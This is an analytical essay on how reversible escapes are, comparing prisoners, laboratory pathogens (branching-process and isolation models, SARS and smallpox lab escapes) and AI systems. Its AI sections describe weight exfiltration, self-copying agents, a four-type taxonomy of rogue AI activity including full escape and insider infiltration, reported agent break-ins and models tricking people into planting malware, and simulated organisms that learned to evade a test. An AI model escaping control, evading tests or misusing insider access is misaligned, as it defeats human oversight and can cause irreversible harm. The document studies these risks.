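# Irreversible escape: pathogens, copied AI systems and the reliability of containment

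## What makes an escape irreversible?

Containment means using barriers, rules and staff to keep something dangerous inside a defined place. Prisons contain people, and high-security laboratories contain viruses and bacteria. AI companies, with far less practice, now contain models they consider too risky to release. An escape is any passage out of containment, whether by accident, by theft or by the contained thing's own action. The possible responses to an escape vary greatly.

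Police know what an escaped prisoner looks like, and catching him reverses the escape because there is only one of him. A virus can escape a laboratory in a technician who has no symptoms. By the time she falls ill, she may have infected others, and then finding her is not enough to contain the virus. An AI model can escape when somebody copies the file that holds its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and the original stays on the company's server, so nothing is missing. Exfiltration is the security term for this unauthorised copying of weights or other data out of a protected system.

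A model might also cause its own escape. Engineers connect models to tools, such as a computer terminal, and have them pursue a task over many steps. A model working this way is called an AI agent. An agent that could install working copies of itself on other machines without human help would be self-copying, and its escape would resemble the virus's more than the file's.

Recalling an escaped pathogen or AI system means finding and removing every case or copy outside containment. An escape is irreversible if recall is impossible, or so slow or expensive that the main harm would happen first. The time at large is the time between an escape and its reversal.

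### The argument from controlled circumstances

The comparison matters because of a proposal that people might be able to live with an AI system they do not trust, provided they control its situation. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines that proposal as part of a longer case for concern. He considers AI systems that make plans, outperform the best humans at some powerful tasks, and understand what gaining power over people would do for them. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. Developers could try to stop such a system from seeking power in unintended ways by working on its objectives, its capabilities or its circumstances, for example by containing it.

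Carlsmith divides circumstances into options and incentives. Controlling options means limiting what the system could do even if it tried. A computer without internet access rules out certain kinds of hacking, and a factory robot may have no way to reach the outside world. Controlling incentives leaves the option open but makes it a bad choice. For example, a system that could lie might choose not to if it knew that people would catch it and that this would set back its objectives. His longest example is Bob, a contractor who wants money for himself. Hiring Bob still works because he gets paid, he has no access to the company's bank account, and social and legal pressures remove most of his reason to steal.

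However, this works because Bob's abilities are limited. If he were a better hacker, he might get into the account unnoticed, and if he were better at avoiding detection, he would have less reason to be honest. Carlsmith concludes that security, monitoring and enforcement have to improve along with the systems they guard, and he allows that other AI systems could help guard them. He also warns that the conditions in which a system is used will never quite match those in which people tested it.

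Carlsmith mentions neither prisons nor biosafety laboratories in that discussion, but he brings up the laboratories a little later, when he turns to the stakes of error. The harm from a bridge failure or plane crash is limited and passive, whereas an engineered virus that escapes a laboratory becomes harder to contain as it spreads. He thinks the virus is the better analogy for a capable AI system that seeks power. Unlike a bridge, a facility storing a virus with a significant chance of killing nearly everyone would need to withstand even a nuclear attack. He then looks at how people have done in their highest-stakes settings, including BSL-4 laboratories (the top biosafety level), nuclear power plants and nuclear weapons facilities, and finds the record "very far from comforting".

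Prisons, which neither passage mentions, are a useful contrast. A prison holds people who would often rather be elsewhere, and it can survive a failure that it can repair. Engineers made planes safe through many crashes, but Carlsmith argues that trial and error leaves much less room for mistakes when nobody can get back what has escaped. The argument therefore depends a good deal on the virus analogy, which he qualifies by saying only that such systems can "perhaps" copy themselves. An AI system that escaped but stayed on one machine would be more like Bob than like a virus.

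### Getting it back, and undoing what it did

Containing something again after it escapes does not undo the harm it did while it was out. A recaptured prisoner may have killed someone. A health service that ends an outbreak by finding every case cannot bring back the people who died. If a company somehow deleted every stolen copy of its model, that would not reverse what the thieves had already done with it.

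An escape can also be irreversible without being catastrophic. A virus that causes mild colds could circulate for ever, and an outdated model could sit on thousands of hard drives, without either doing much harm.

Current terms for AI incidents don't separate irreversible escapes from other failures. A definition in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, from November 2026, covers incidents in which operators find it difficult to "stop, steer or reverse" what a system does. Operators could reverse a system's actions and still not know where the system itself has gone. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes guidance from three US agencies that uses the term "control incident" for significant actions by a highly capable agent that breach the limits on its task or on human oversight, without an operator or an attacker directing them. Such an incident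 could be over in a minute, with the model still on its own server and nothing outside to recall. A count of control incidents is therefore not a count of irreversible escapes, and would probably greatly overstate their number.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein complained that "irreversible" remains poorly defined, first for environmental harm in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) and then more generally in *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010). Because time runs one way, any loss is in a sense irreversible, even a broken cup. Sunstein describes two ways to make the term more specific. One is based on the value of precautions that keep choices open, and the other on the distinctive, even unique, character of certain losses. For escapes, the first applies mainly to whether what escaped can be recalled, because people who cannot get it back no longer have a choice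 about it, and the second applies to the harm the escape causes.

### Degrees of time and cost

Irreversibility also matters in environmental policy, where the 1992 Rio Declaration made threats of "serious or irreversible damage" a ground for acting before the science is certain. To clarify the term, Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses. For each, he asks what kinds of thing it applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative.

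His distinctions help explain what makes an escape irreversible. The laws of nature are rarely the obstacle, since they don't prevent officials from finding every copy of a file or every person carrying a virus. The medical sense, in which no treatment will restore a patient, describes the harm better than it describes the thing that escaped. Recall usually depends on something closer to the economic sense: how many people, how much money, and how much disruption a society will put up with. This is why the definition of irreversible escape given above is partly evaluative. "So long" and "so much" require judgement, and two sensible officials could disagree about whether an outbreak that ended after a year of quarantines was reversible.

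Climate science tends to be more precise about the word "irreversible", attaching a duration to it. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), a review by the United Nations' climate panel, describes a "quasi-certain irreversibility of a millennia time scale" for the 22% of emitted carbon dioxide that stays in the atmosphere. Even that eventually ends, but too late to help people whose coasts are under water in the meantime.

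An escape is reversible if people can recall what escaped before it does most of its harm. Suppose a recall takes two years. If the pathogen or AI system would need ten years to do serious damage, people can finish the recall in time. If it would need only a week, the recall will come too late to prevent most of the harm.

### Copying, spreading, hiding

People who call an escape irreversible often mean one of three things without saying which: what escaped can exist in many copies, it spreads without help, or it can hide. Each of these properties makes recall harder in a different way.

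An escape is harder to reverse when there are more copies, because searchers have to find every one. If they have a 99% chance of finding any given copy, they succeed 99 times in 100 when only one is outside. With 100 copies, they find the whole set only about 37 times in 100, and with 1,000 copies, about once in 23,000 attempts. This calculation assumes that the searches are independent, but real ones aren't. One arrested thief may name all his buyers, and one good hiding place may shelter every copy in it. Even so, more copies make a complete recall less likely.

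If an escaped pathogen or AI system spreads, the number of cases or copies outside containment can grow while people search for them. Epidemiologists measure spread by the reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that one case produces before it is removed. The same measure works for copies of an AI system. If R is 2, one case leads to two, then four, and the tenth round alone adds 1,024. If R is one half, a chain that starts from one case reaches an average of two cases, including the first, before it stops. A chain can keep growing only if R is above 1, and even then it can die out by chance while it is still small, for instance because the first carrier happened to stay at home.

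Because the definition includes the words "before it is removed", R depends on the response as well as on the virus. A health service can lower R by isolating infected people sooner. R is zero for a prisoner because he produces no further prisoners.

Drifting is a different kind of spread. Carlsmith mentions nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and hard to stop from spreading. But it becomes more dilute as it spreads, and the total amount never exceeds what the accident released.

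An escape is harder to reverse when whatever escaped can stay hidden. Nobody searches for an escape they haven't noticed, so the recall starts late, and nobody can be sure that the last copy has gone. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection has not kept pace with what AI systems can do, and that people can neither contain nor control what they cannot see. An escaped prisoner has to work at hiding, because he can be noticed when he gets food, finds somewhere to sleep or telephones his family. A virus needs no such effort to go unnoticed in a carrier who has no symptoms, and a file on an unplugged drive gives off no signal.

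Concealment can evolve through selection alone, without a mind. Carlsmith recounts an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit the replication rate of simulated organisms. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's rate in an isolated test environment and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs to make them harder to recognise, and the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, so that some of the fast ones passed the test.

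| | Copyable | Spreads by itself | Able to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped prisoner | No | No | Yes, with constant effort |
| Escaped virus | Yes | Yes, from host to host | Yes, in carriers without symptoms |
| Leaked weights file | Yes, exactly and cheaply | No | Yes, on any disconnected drive |
| Self-copying AI agent | Yes | Yes, where it can reach suitable machines | Possibly, and deliberately |

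The weights file is the easiest of the four to copy, but it does nothing by itself. A stolen file stays where the thief put it until a person or a program copies it again. One could still calculate an R for it, the average number of further recipients to whom each holder passes the file, but that number would measure demand. A model that thousands of people want and can run might spread as fast as an infection. If a single thief keeps the model for his own use, the search is for one holder, though he may have copies in more than one place.

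### Four types of rogue AI activity

In 2026, news reports began to use phrases such as "rogue AI" and "broke out of containment" for quite different events. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026), Sourbut argues that without clearer distinctions people will overreact to some events and underreact to others. He distinguishes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. The first two have already happened, and he treats the other two as hypothetical but perhaps near. Whether anyone can reverse such an event depends mostly on where the model's weights end up, which the type of event alone does not determine.

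**Breaking in** is unauthorised access to someone else's system. A model can do this without moving its own weights. Sourbut regards break-ins as a fact of life on the internet, costing trillions of dollars a year worldwide but still largely manageable, because defenders find and patch the holes. Victims can also change their keys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), issued after AI agents got into the company's systems that July, advised users to replace their access tokens. These measures don't bring back data that has already left, so if the intruder took a model's weights, a reversible break-in has led to an escape that may well be irreversible.

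**Breaking out** means getting past the limits of the environment people placed the system in. Models can also reach real people without breaking out. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, from August 2026, describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models tried to trick people into putting malware into an open-source software project. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, as Eurasia Review notes, so the models did not have to break out. A model that breaks out can do damage elsewhere while it still runs on its developer's machines, where the developer can switch it off. The escape is reversible as long as the model still runs there, somebody notices, and it has left nothing outside that can keep running without it.

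**Full escape** puts a working copy of the model on machines that its developer does not control. This is the type of escape that can become irreversible, though it may not be at first. A single copy on a rented server can still be shut down if the hosting company can close the account. But switching off the developer's own data centre no longer stops the model, and if the model can copy itself, the number of copies may grow while people are still working out whom to contact.

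The term **insider infiltration** suggests a system that uses its legitimate access to an organisation against that organisation's interests. The system does not have to breach containment, and at first there is nothing outside the organisation to recover. The organisation can withdraw access the day it learns of the problem. Until then, the system may be involved in the safeguards meant to contain it, and could use that position to arrange a full escape.

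## Why can escaped prisoners usually be recaptured?

Prisoners escape regularly, but most are recaptured. *Catch 'em if you can* (Peterson, 2024) studied 610 people who had escaped from American prisons and jails. More than 91% were back in custody within a year, and very few stayed out for more than a few days. *Escapes From Correctional Custody* (Peterson, Fera and Mellow, 2016) appears to describe the same group: 611 inmates who took part in 503 escapes from 398 facilities. *Jeff Mellow*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile of Mellow, dates those escapes to 2009 and reports that more than 92% of the inmates ended up back in custody. The two percentages are therefore probably not independent evidence, and the data are fairly old.

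### Break-outs and walk-aways

Nobody knows exactly how many prisoners escape in the United States each year. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, the federal agency that counts prisoners, collects figures, but LEX 18's *How common are prison escapes in the US?* explains that the bureau doesn't separate break-outs from absences without leave, such as failing to report back from a job outside. WGCU News (2023) goes slightly too far in reporting that the country has no national data on escapes. It also reports that there is no single definition of an escape. If officers catch a man within minutes of his breaking out, some places may record only an attempted escape.

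The available figures suggest that escapes have fallen steeply. According to Slate's *How Often Do Prisoners Escape* (2001), 14,307 prisoners escaped in 1994 and 13,346 returned. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mississippi prison escape* reports 2,001 escapes in 2013, or about one for every 750 prisoners. Some of the fall may come from changes in what states report. The bureau's *Prisoners in 2023* (Mueller and Kluckow, 2025) counts 1,254,224 people in state and federal prisons but leaves escapes out of its figures for releases. LEX 18 quotes Marc Bullaro, a former assistant deputy warden at the Rikers Island jail, as estimating that there are probably still about 2,000 escapes a year.

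Most escaped prisoners were held in places with little or no security. CBS News' *Prison escapes in America* found more than 1,100 escapes in 26 states over five years. Montana had 381 of them, largely because the state moves many people to halfway houses so that they can look for work. All but three of Montana's escapes were from unsecured facilities. An older survey, described in Prison Legal News' *Prison Population Up, Escapes Down*, counted over 15,000 escapes in 1989 and 1990. Only 755, about 5%, were from medium or maximum security.

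England and Wales keep the categories apart. The prison and probation service, HMPPS (2026), counts an escape when a prisoner breaches the perimeter of a closed prison or gets away from the staff escorting him. If he walks out of an open prison, where no physical barrier stops him, he has absconded. Its figures for the year to March 2026 were:

| | Number | Still at large after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
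| Escapes from closed prisons | 0 | 0 |
| Escapes from escorts | 14 | 4 |
| Absconds from open prisons | 78 | 30 |
| Failures to return from temporary release | 51 | 12 |

Prisoners tend to escape where security is weakest, which here was during journeys. But contractors lost only 11 prisoners in 589,420 escorted journeys, or about one in every 54,000. Category A prisoners, whose escape would be most dangerous, have escaped twice in 29 years.

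The table leaves out the 192 people HMPPS released by mistake, more than all the escapes, absconds and failures to return put together. This can happen when staff miscalculate a sentence or misplace a warrant. Some of these errors take a long time to discover. HMPPS recorded 54 of the previous year's errors only after the reporting period had closed.

### Time at large

About a third of the people in the table, 46 of 143, were still out after 30 days, whereas Peterson found that very few American escapees stayed out more than a few days. One reason for the difference is that most of the British cases are walk-aways, and Peterson found that walk-aways stayed out longer and were less likely to be back within the year. Another may be that he collected cases from public sources, which probably favour escapes that made the news.

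Estimates of how long escapees stay out vary with the sample. Decision Science News, a blog, analysed state records and concluded that an escapee would probably be back within a day, although a reader pointed out that the data missed a man who had stayed out for months. Craun and Guiton (2023), researchers at the US Sentencing Commission, found a median of one month among people sentenced for escape in federal courts, according to Crime in America's *Is It Possible To Safely Release Prison Inmates Early After Committing Murders?*. This sample probably leans towards long absences, because a prisoner who comes back after an hour may never face a federal charge. The typical time at large seems to be days for a break-out from a secure prison and weeks for many walk-aways.

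The easiest escapes take the longest to reverse. Peterson told Scripps News, in an interview carried by LEX 18, that this is because the few people who stay free often pose no serious risk, so nobody launches a national manhunt. American federal prison camps are an extreme example. Some have no fence, and a former case manager said in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Federal prison escapes an issue* that "anybody can escape from any camp any minute of any day". Twelve of the prisoners who escaped in 2020 were still missing the following year.

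### Violence

*Analysis of “Powder Keg Theory” in State Escape Statutes* reviews research showing that even prisoners who force their way out are rarely violent at any point up to recapture. This contradicts the view, sometimes taken by American courts, that every escapee is liable to become violent during the escape or the chase. In the survey of 1989 and 1990, escaping inmates killed five private citizens, fewer than one for every 3,000 escapes. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Escape Offenses* found that 2% of federal escape cases in fiscal 2025 involved force or the threat of it.

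Escapes can cause serious harm even though violence is rare. In Craun and Guiton's report, 36.2% of escapees were arrested for or accused of a crime while at large, and about a fifth of those crimes were violent. In one of the worst cases, Gonzalo Lopez, a convicted killer, escaped from a prison bus in Texas in 2022 and murdered a family of five during his three weeks on the run.

### One body, many searchers

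A fugitive can't stay out of sight all the time, and without papers he will struggle to rent a room or get a regular job. Peterson told CBS News that escapees are usually so busy finding food, shelter, water and clothing that they don't often turn to violence.

An escaped prisoner is greatly outnumbered by the people looking for him, and publicity adds to their number. LEX 18 cites a 2005 study of the television programme *America's Most Wanted*, which found that an escapee's risk of capture was seven times as great after he featured on it. He also has to avoid capture every day, because being caught once ends his escape. If he has a 10% chance of being caught on any given day, his chance of still being free after 30 days is about 4%, and his average time at large is 10 days. If a better search doubles the daily chance to 20%, the average falls to 5 days.

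Real fugitives don't face the same risk of capture every day, since those who avoid it for the first week may have found somewhere to hide. But the search can resume at any time, and there is still only one person to find. Corrections1 lists a case in which a man left prison for a halfway house in 1995, disappeared, and was back in custody 29 years after he was last seen.

### What an escape costs

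A simple formula gives the harm that a prison system should expect from escapes:

expected harm per year = escapes per year × harm per day at large × average days at large

Take an imaginary system with 20 escapes a year, in which each escapee does one unit of harm per day.

| | Escapes per year | Average days at large | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Stronger walls | 10 | 10 | 100 |
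| Faster recapture | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 5 | 50 |

Halving the number of escapes reduces harm as much as halving the average time at large, so the government can choose whichever is cheaper. If publicity made capture seven times as likely each day, the average time at large would fall to a seventh and harm would fall to about 29 units. Better walls would have to prevent 17 of the 20 escapes to match that. If an escape never ends, the number of days at large has no limit, and the formula needs a different form.

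The averages can mislead when a prison system holds very different people. Suppose ten men walk out of an open prison and each does 0.1 units of harm a day for 50 days, a total of 50 units. One dangerous man breaks out of a closed prison and does 10 units a day, but police catch him in two days, which adds 20. The true total is 70 units. Across all eleven men, the averages are one unit of harm a day and about 46 days at large, so the formula gives roughly 500 units. The error arises because police search hardest for the man who does the most harm. A prison service should therefore do the calculation separately for each type of prisoner.

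The formula also leaves out harm during the break-out, such as an injury to a guard, which recapture cannot reduce. It also assumes that harm builds up at a constant daily rate. That assumption can be poor for a single escape, as Lopez's victims show, though it may be accurate enough over thousands of escapes.

### Accepting some escapes

Prison services grade security in a way that fits this formula, though they don't publish it as their policy. They spend heavily on walls and guards for prisoners who would do great harm in a day if they escaped, and much less on those who would probably go to see their family. In England and Wales, a Category A prisoner is held behind barriers that almost nobody has got past since the 1990s, while a man near the end of his sentence may live in an open prison that he could leave on foot.

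Temporary release goes further, because the prison lets the prisoner out and relies on him to come back. HMPPS recorded 404,005 such releases in the year to March 2026. Prisoners failed to return 51 times, and in 20 cases the main failure was an offence committed while out. Ending the scheme would have prevented those failures, but it would also have stopped about 7,900 releases for each failure to return. The government tightened the rules between 2013 and 2015, and releases fell from 530,886 to 320,582 a year. In 2019 it encouraged governors to use temporary release earlier and more often, because it helps prisoners resettle. A large Ministry of Justice study published in 2018 had linked more use of it, in suitable cases, to a small but statistically significant fall in reoffending.

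Prisons can also learn by trial and error, which Carlsmith thought very risky for things that nobody can get back. In 2023, an inmate broke out of Chester County Prison in Pennsylvania, and officers caught him within minutes. The prison added barbed wire to the roof, but later that year Danelo Cavalcante, a convicted murderer, got out in much the same way. He was free for two weeks, which frightened the public, but police caught him and the prison could try another fix.

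### Alcatraz and Guzmán

In June 1962 Frank Morris and the brothers John and Clarence Anglin escaped from Alcatraz, an island prison in San Francisco Bay, on a home-made raft. Nobody has established what happened to them. The FBI closed its investigation in 1979, believing they had probably drowned, and passed the case to the US Marshals, who have kept it open.

If the men drowned, their escape lasted a few hours, and recapture was neither possible nor necessary. If they reached land, they did what the mechanism above makes very difficult, and no later crime by them has been confirmed. Either way, the harm seems to have been small. It was also limited by their lifespans, because a prisoner who evades every search still ages and can't copy himself. Morris would have turned 100 in September 2026.

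Even Joaquín Guzmán, who led Mexico's Sinaloa drug cartel, was recaptured after both of his escapes from high-security prisons. He first escaped in January 2001, with help from staff, and stayed free for 13 years until Mexican forces caught him in February 2014. In July 2015 he escaped from another prison through a tunnel about a mile long, which his associates had dug to the shower in his cell. He was recaptured just under six months later.

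Guzmán had one body, like any other fugitive, but he did not have to find his own food or shelter. His cartel could supply houses, money, guards and warnings of raids, and could bribe some of the people looking for him. He stayed out for years instead of days and could do far more harm in a day than a man hiding in a barn, so the formula's last two terms both rose. Stronger walls would not have fully solved the problem, because his organisation breached the prison from outside and corrupted staff inside.

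Even so, the authorities caught him twice, and each time a single arrest ended the escape. Mexico extradited him to the United States in 2017, and he is serving a life sentence in the federal supermax prison in Colorado. His cartel had other leaders and kept selling drugs.

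## When can an escaped pathogen still be stopped?

The formula for the harm from prison escapes doesn't work for pathogens, because the daily harm can grow. One infected laboratory worker may recover without infecting anybody, or may start an epidemic that lasts for decades. The outcome depends a lot on luck during the first few cases. After that, it depends on whether a health service can get the reproduction number, R, below 1 while there are still few enough cases to find.

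### Luck in the first few cases

Epidemiologists model the start of an outbreak as a branching process. The first case infects a random number of people, each of them infects a random number more, and so on. The chain dies out if a whole round of cases infects nobody.

Let q be the probability that a chain starting from one case dies out. If the first case infects three people, all three of their chains have to die out, which has probability q × q × q. If the first case infects nobody, the chain is already over. Averaging over all the numbers of people that the first case might infect gives an equation with q on both sides. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, worked it out for a distribution with two parameters. One is R, and the other, k, describes how evenly infections are shared out. When k is small, a few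 people cause most of them. The equation is:

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

The equation for q, the probability that the chain dies out, always has the solution q = 1. If R is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the true probability. If R is 1 or below, there is no smaller solution and the chain is certain to die out.

The average case infects two people in every row of this table, so only k differs:

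| R = 2 | Cases that infect nobody | Chance that one escape dies out (q) | Chance that at least one of ten escapes takes hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally infectious (large k) | 14% | 0.20 | Over 99.9% |
| k = 1 | 33% | 0.50 | 99.9% |
| k = 0.16 | 66% | 0.84 | 83% |

Lloyd-Smith and colleagues estimated the value of 0.16 for SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread to 29 countries in 2003. Most single escapes of a virus like that would die out without intervention. The rest would tend to grow explosively, because a chain of infection that survives has usually included someone who infected many people.

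Uneven spread gives little protection against repeated escapes. With R at 2 and k at 0.16, ten separate escapes all die out only about 17% of the time. Five escapes all die out about 41% of the time, so a laboratory whose first five escapes died out might wrongly conclude that its virus could not spread.

The chance that a single outbreak will die out by itself also falls quickly as more people become infectious. Ten people who are infectious at the same time are equivalent to ten escapes. With 26, the chance is about 1%.

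COVID-19 seems to have spread even more unevenly than SARS. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put k at about 0.1, with roughly 10% of infected people causing 80% of the spread. With R at 2.5, the equation gives about an 86% chance that the chain of infections from a single imported case dies out. But infected travellers kept arriving, and each arrival was another chance for the virus to start a sustained outbreak.

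The equation assumes that R and k stay the same and that each person's infections are independent of everyone else's, but a health service tries to lower R. If it lowers R to 0.5 when there are 100 cases, it should expect about 100 more, and the average number of new cases per round falls below one after seven rounds of infection. If it only lowers R to 0.9, it should expect about 900 more cases over 44 rounds. If each round takes a week, the first outbreak lasts about seven weeks and the second about ten months. Both outbreaks would end if R stayed that low, but a government might not keep its quarantines going long enough to end the second.

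### Infection before symptoms

A health service without a vaccine can still isolate people who fall ill, and trace and quarantine their contacts. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, used a mathematical model to find out when this is enough. They considered both R0, the value of R before anybody responds and while nobody is immune, and θ (theta), the share of infections that people pass on before they develop symptoms or without ever developing them.

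If isolation prevents a fraction e of the infections that people with symptoms would otherwise cause, the reproduction number becomes:

R = R0 × (1 − e + eθ)

Even with perfect isolation (e = 1), an average case infects R0 × θ people before showing symptoms. If that number is above 1, the outbreak keeps growing however quickly doctors isolate the sick. Isolation alone can therefore stop an outbreak only if θ is less than 1/R0.

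For SARS, Fraser and colleagues found no evidence of infection before symptoms, and estimated that θ, the share of transmission that occurs before or without symptoms, was at most 11%. Patients became most infectious five to ten days after falling ill, which gave hospitals time to isolate them. With R0 at 3 and θ at 11%, perfect isolation would reduce R to 0.33, and isolation that was 90% effective would reduce it to 0.6. At 75% effectiveness, R would be almost exactly 1, so even with SARS there was only moderate room for error.

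The virus behind COVID-19 was much worse in this respect. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* estimated θ at 62% (uncertainty range 50% to 92%). Its θ is slightly broader than the 2004 definition because it covers all infections that don't come from direct contact with somebody who has symptoms. The last column below shows R0 multiplied by θ.

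| | R0 | θ | People infected by an average case despite perfect isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | Under 11% | Under 0.5 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | Under 20% | Up to 2 |
| Pandemic influenza | If 2 | 30% to 50% | 0.6 to 1 |
| HIV | Up to about 5 | Over 80% | Up to 4 or 5 |
| SARS-CoV-2 | 2 to 3 | About 62% | 1.2 to 1.9 |

HIV is not especially transmissible outside high-risk groups, yet isolation and contact tracing would have done little to stop its early spread, because people pass it on for years before they fall ill. Smallpox is easier to stop despite its much higher R0. Fraser and colleagues found that isolating 90% of smallpox patients might not be enough, but adding effective contact tracing would control an outbreak even at the top of the R0 range.

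Influenza is closer to being controllable than the study's description of it as "very difficult to control" suggests. The study could give only an upper limit of 21 for its R0, based on an outbreak in a boys' boarding school, whereas most estimates for past pandemics lie between 1.3 and 2. At an R0 of 2, perfect isolation might just work. But perfect isolation means isolating people as soon as they have symptoms, and somebody who starts to feel ill at work will often stay until the end of the day. That delay matters because influenza takes only about three days to pass from one person to the next. In the model, any delay before isolation counts as a higher θ.

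*Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) treats R0 and θ as a useful rule of thumb but adds many practical complications. Distinctive symptoms make cases easier to find, and widespread testing can find infected people who have no symptoms. A virus may also change as it spreads, so an outbreak that a few measures could have stopped in the first month may need many more in the sixth.

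Thompson and colleagues point out that health officials use "controllable" in several senses. It can mean eliminating the pathogen from an area, holding R below 1, or keeping severe illness at a level that hospitals can manage. Only elimination everywhere outside the laboratory would count as recall. Thompson and colleagues also distinguish outbreaks that people bring under control from those that fade out by chance. This matters for judging the record of laboratory escapes, because a chain of transmission that would have ended anyway isn't evidence that the health service's response worked.

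The SARS epidemic began naturally, but it shows that a pathogen can sometimes be stopped even after it has spread too widely to die out by chance. *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS* gives over 8,000 reported cases and 774 deaths before the World Health Organization (WHO) announced in July 2003 that the human chain of infection was broken.

### A simulated escape in Rotterdam

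Nobody has had a comparable success with influenza, so researchers have had to study its containment in simulations. In *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013) used census and survey data to model the Dutch population person by person, including households, schools and workplaces. They infected one of the 50 to 150 workers at an imaginary high-security laboratory in Rotterdam and tracked the virus's spread. They ran each version of the model 1,000 times.

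The simulated authorities responded three days after the first warning by closing the laboratory, quarantining its workers' households, and tracing the contacts of each case they found. They also shut 90% of the schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks. They detected 60% of the infections among a case's close contacts and 30% of the infections passed on through chance encounters. Merler and colleagues counted an outbreak as stopped if the disease was gone within five months and had infected fewer than 1,000 people.

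With no response, the chance of a large outbreak rose from about 25% at an R0 of 1.1 to more than 80% at an R0 above 2. The 80% figure is close to what the branching equation gives when everyone is equally infectious, so the simulated people probably varied little in how many others they infected. With more superspreading, more escapes would have died out on their own.

The response cut the risk to below 10% when R0 was below 1.5. Most of the outbreaks it stopped were tiny, with a median of three infections and two traced cases. The largest effort at an R0 of 1.5 involved tracing 58 cases and isolating about 500 people. The response would often fail against a virus like the 1918 flu, with an R0 of 1.8 or more.

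Most of the remaining risk at low R0 came from escapes that nobody noticed. In these runs, the infected worker passed the virus to a stranger, nobody detected a case among colleagues or their families, and investigators had no reason to link later cases to the laboratory. For R0 above 1.5, escapes went unnoticed in this way in up to 5% of runs. When the authorities detected only 40% of infections among close contacts instead of 60%, up to 15% of runs had an unnoticed escape. An undetected epidemic eventually infected about half the population. When the authorities noticed an escape in time and R0 was below 1.5, they stopped it in nearly every run.

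Responders also had more time when the virus spread slowly. At an R0 of 1.2, a delay of up to 30 days between the first warning and the response could still be tolerable if they detected more than 60% of infections among close contacts. At an R0 of 1.5, they had about 10 days and needed to detect more than 80%. At higher R0 values, they had three to five days at most.

The risk also depended on location. For R0 below 1.5, an escape in rural Wales was three to five times less likely to start a large outbreak than one in London, and the risk in Paris was three to four times as high as in Rotterdam. A government could consider this when choosing a site, although it would also have to persuade specialists to work there.

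These results come from a model that optimistically assumes that doctors near the laboratory are already alert and that staff can link an odd case of flu to an accident within days. But the model also leaves out antiviral drugs and vaccines, which could make containment easier. Merler and colleagues thought that treating cases and their close contacts with antivirals would add little to quarantine, and that treating a whole district might help a great deal but would be very hard to organise.

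### Escapes that people stopped

SARS escaped from laboratories several times within a year of the end of the epidemic. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) describes how a student in Singapore caught it in August 2003 while working with West Nile virus samples that were contaminated with SARS. Officials identified 84 contacts and put 25 of them in home quarantine. In December a scientist in Taipei caught it after cleaning up a leaking waste bag without proper protection, because he was hurrying to catch a flight to Singapore. Neither man infected anyone else.

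After the third escape, in Beijing, the virus did spread. A 26-year-old student at the National Institute of Virology fell ill in late March 2004 and travelled home to Anhui province by train. According to CDC's *SARS Update* (2004), she infected her mother, who died, and a nurse who had looked after her. The nurse infected five more people. Another researcher at the institute caught the virus separately. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) reports that doctors had seen patients in open wards at seven hospitals before anybody suspected SARS. The authorities then isolated or quarantined nearly 700 people in Beijing alone.

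No new cases appeared after 29 April. WHO judged the chain of transmission broken only after the last patient had been isolated for more than three weeks, as CIDRAP's *WHO says SARS outbreak is contained, but cause still unclear* (2004) reported. That is about twice the ten days SARS can take to produce symptoms.

Investigators later found that two more students at the institute had caught SARS in February without infecting anybody else. Their cases became officially known only in May, through antibody tests. So at least two escapes from the institute had ended before the one that made the news.

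There were 13 known laboratory-linked cases after the epidemic, six in people exposed at work and seven in contacts. Eleven of the 13 infected nobody, one infected two people and one infected five. A small k describes this kind of uneven spread, although the sample is very small and isolation prevented some infections.

SARS also spread slowly enough to give the Beijing authorities time to respond. About four weeks passed between the student's first symptoms and the large quarantines, and in that time SARS went through three rounds of infection. Influenza, at three days a round, would have gone through nine. With an R of 2, the ninth round alone would have averaged about 500 new cases.

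Smallpox escaped in Birmingham, England, in 1978, less than a year after the last natural case anywhere. Janet Parker, a medical photographer, worked above a smallpox laboratory at the university's medical school. She fell ill in August, but doctors took about two weeks to diagnose smallpox, and she died in September. Health officials traced, vaccinated and quarantined her contacts, and the only other person to catch the disease was her mother, who survived. *Preparation for the next pandemic* repeats the usual explanation, that the virus travelled through a poorly maintained service duct. An official inquiry favoured that explanation, but a court case against the university failed, and nobody has proved how the virus reached her.

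Officials in Birmingham had advantages they would lack against a new virus. A vaccine existed and could protect people even after exposure, and the smallpox rash is hard to miss once someone suspects the disease. A 1966 outbreak suggests how much the symptoms mattered. A photographer in the same department caught a milder strain, and more than 70 other people were infected before the outbreak ended.

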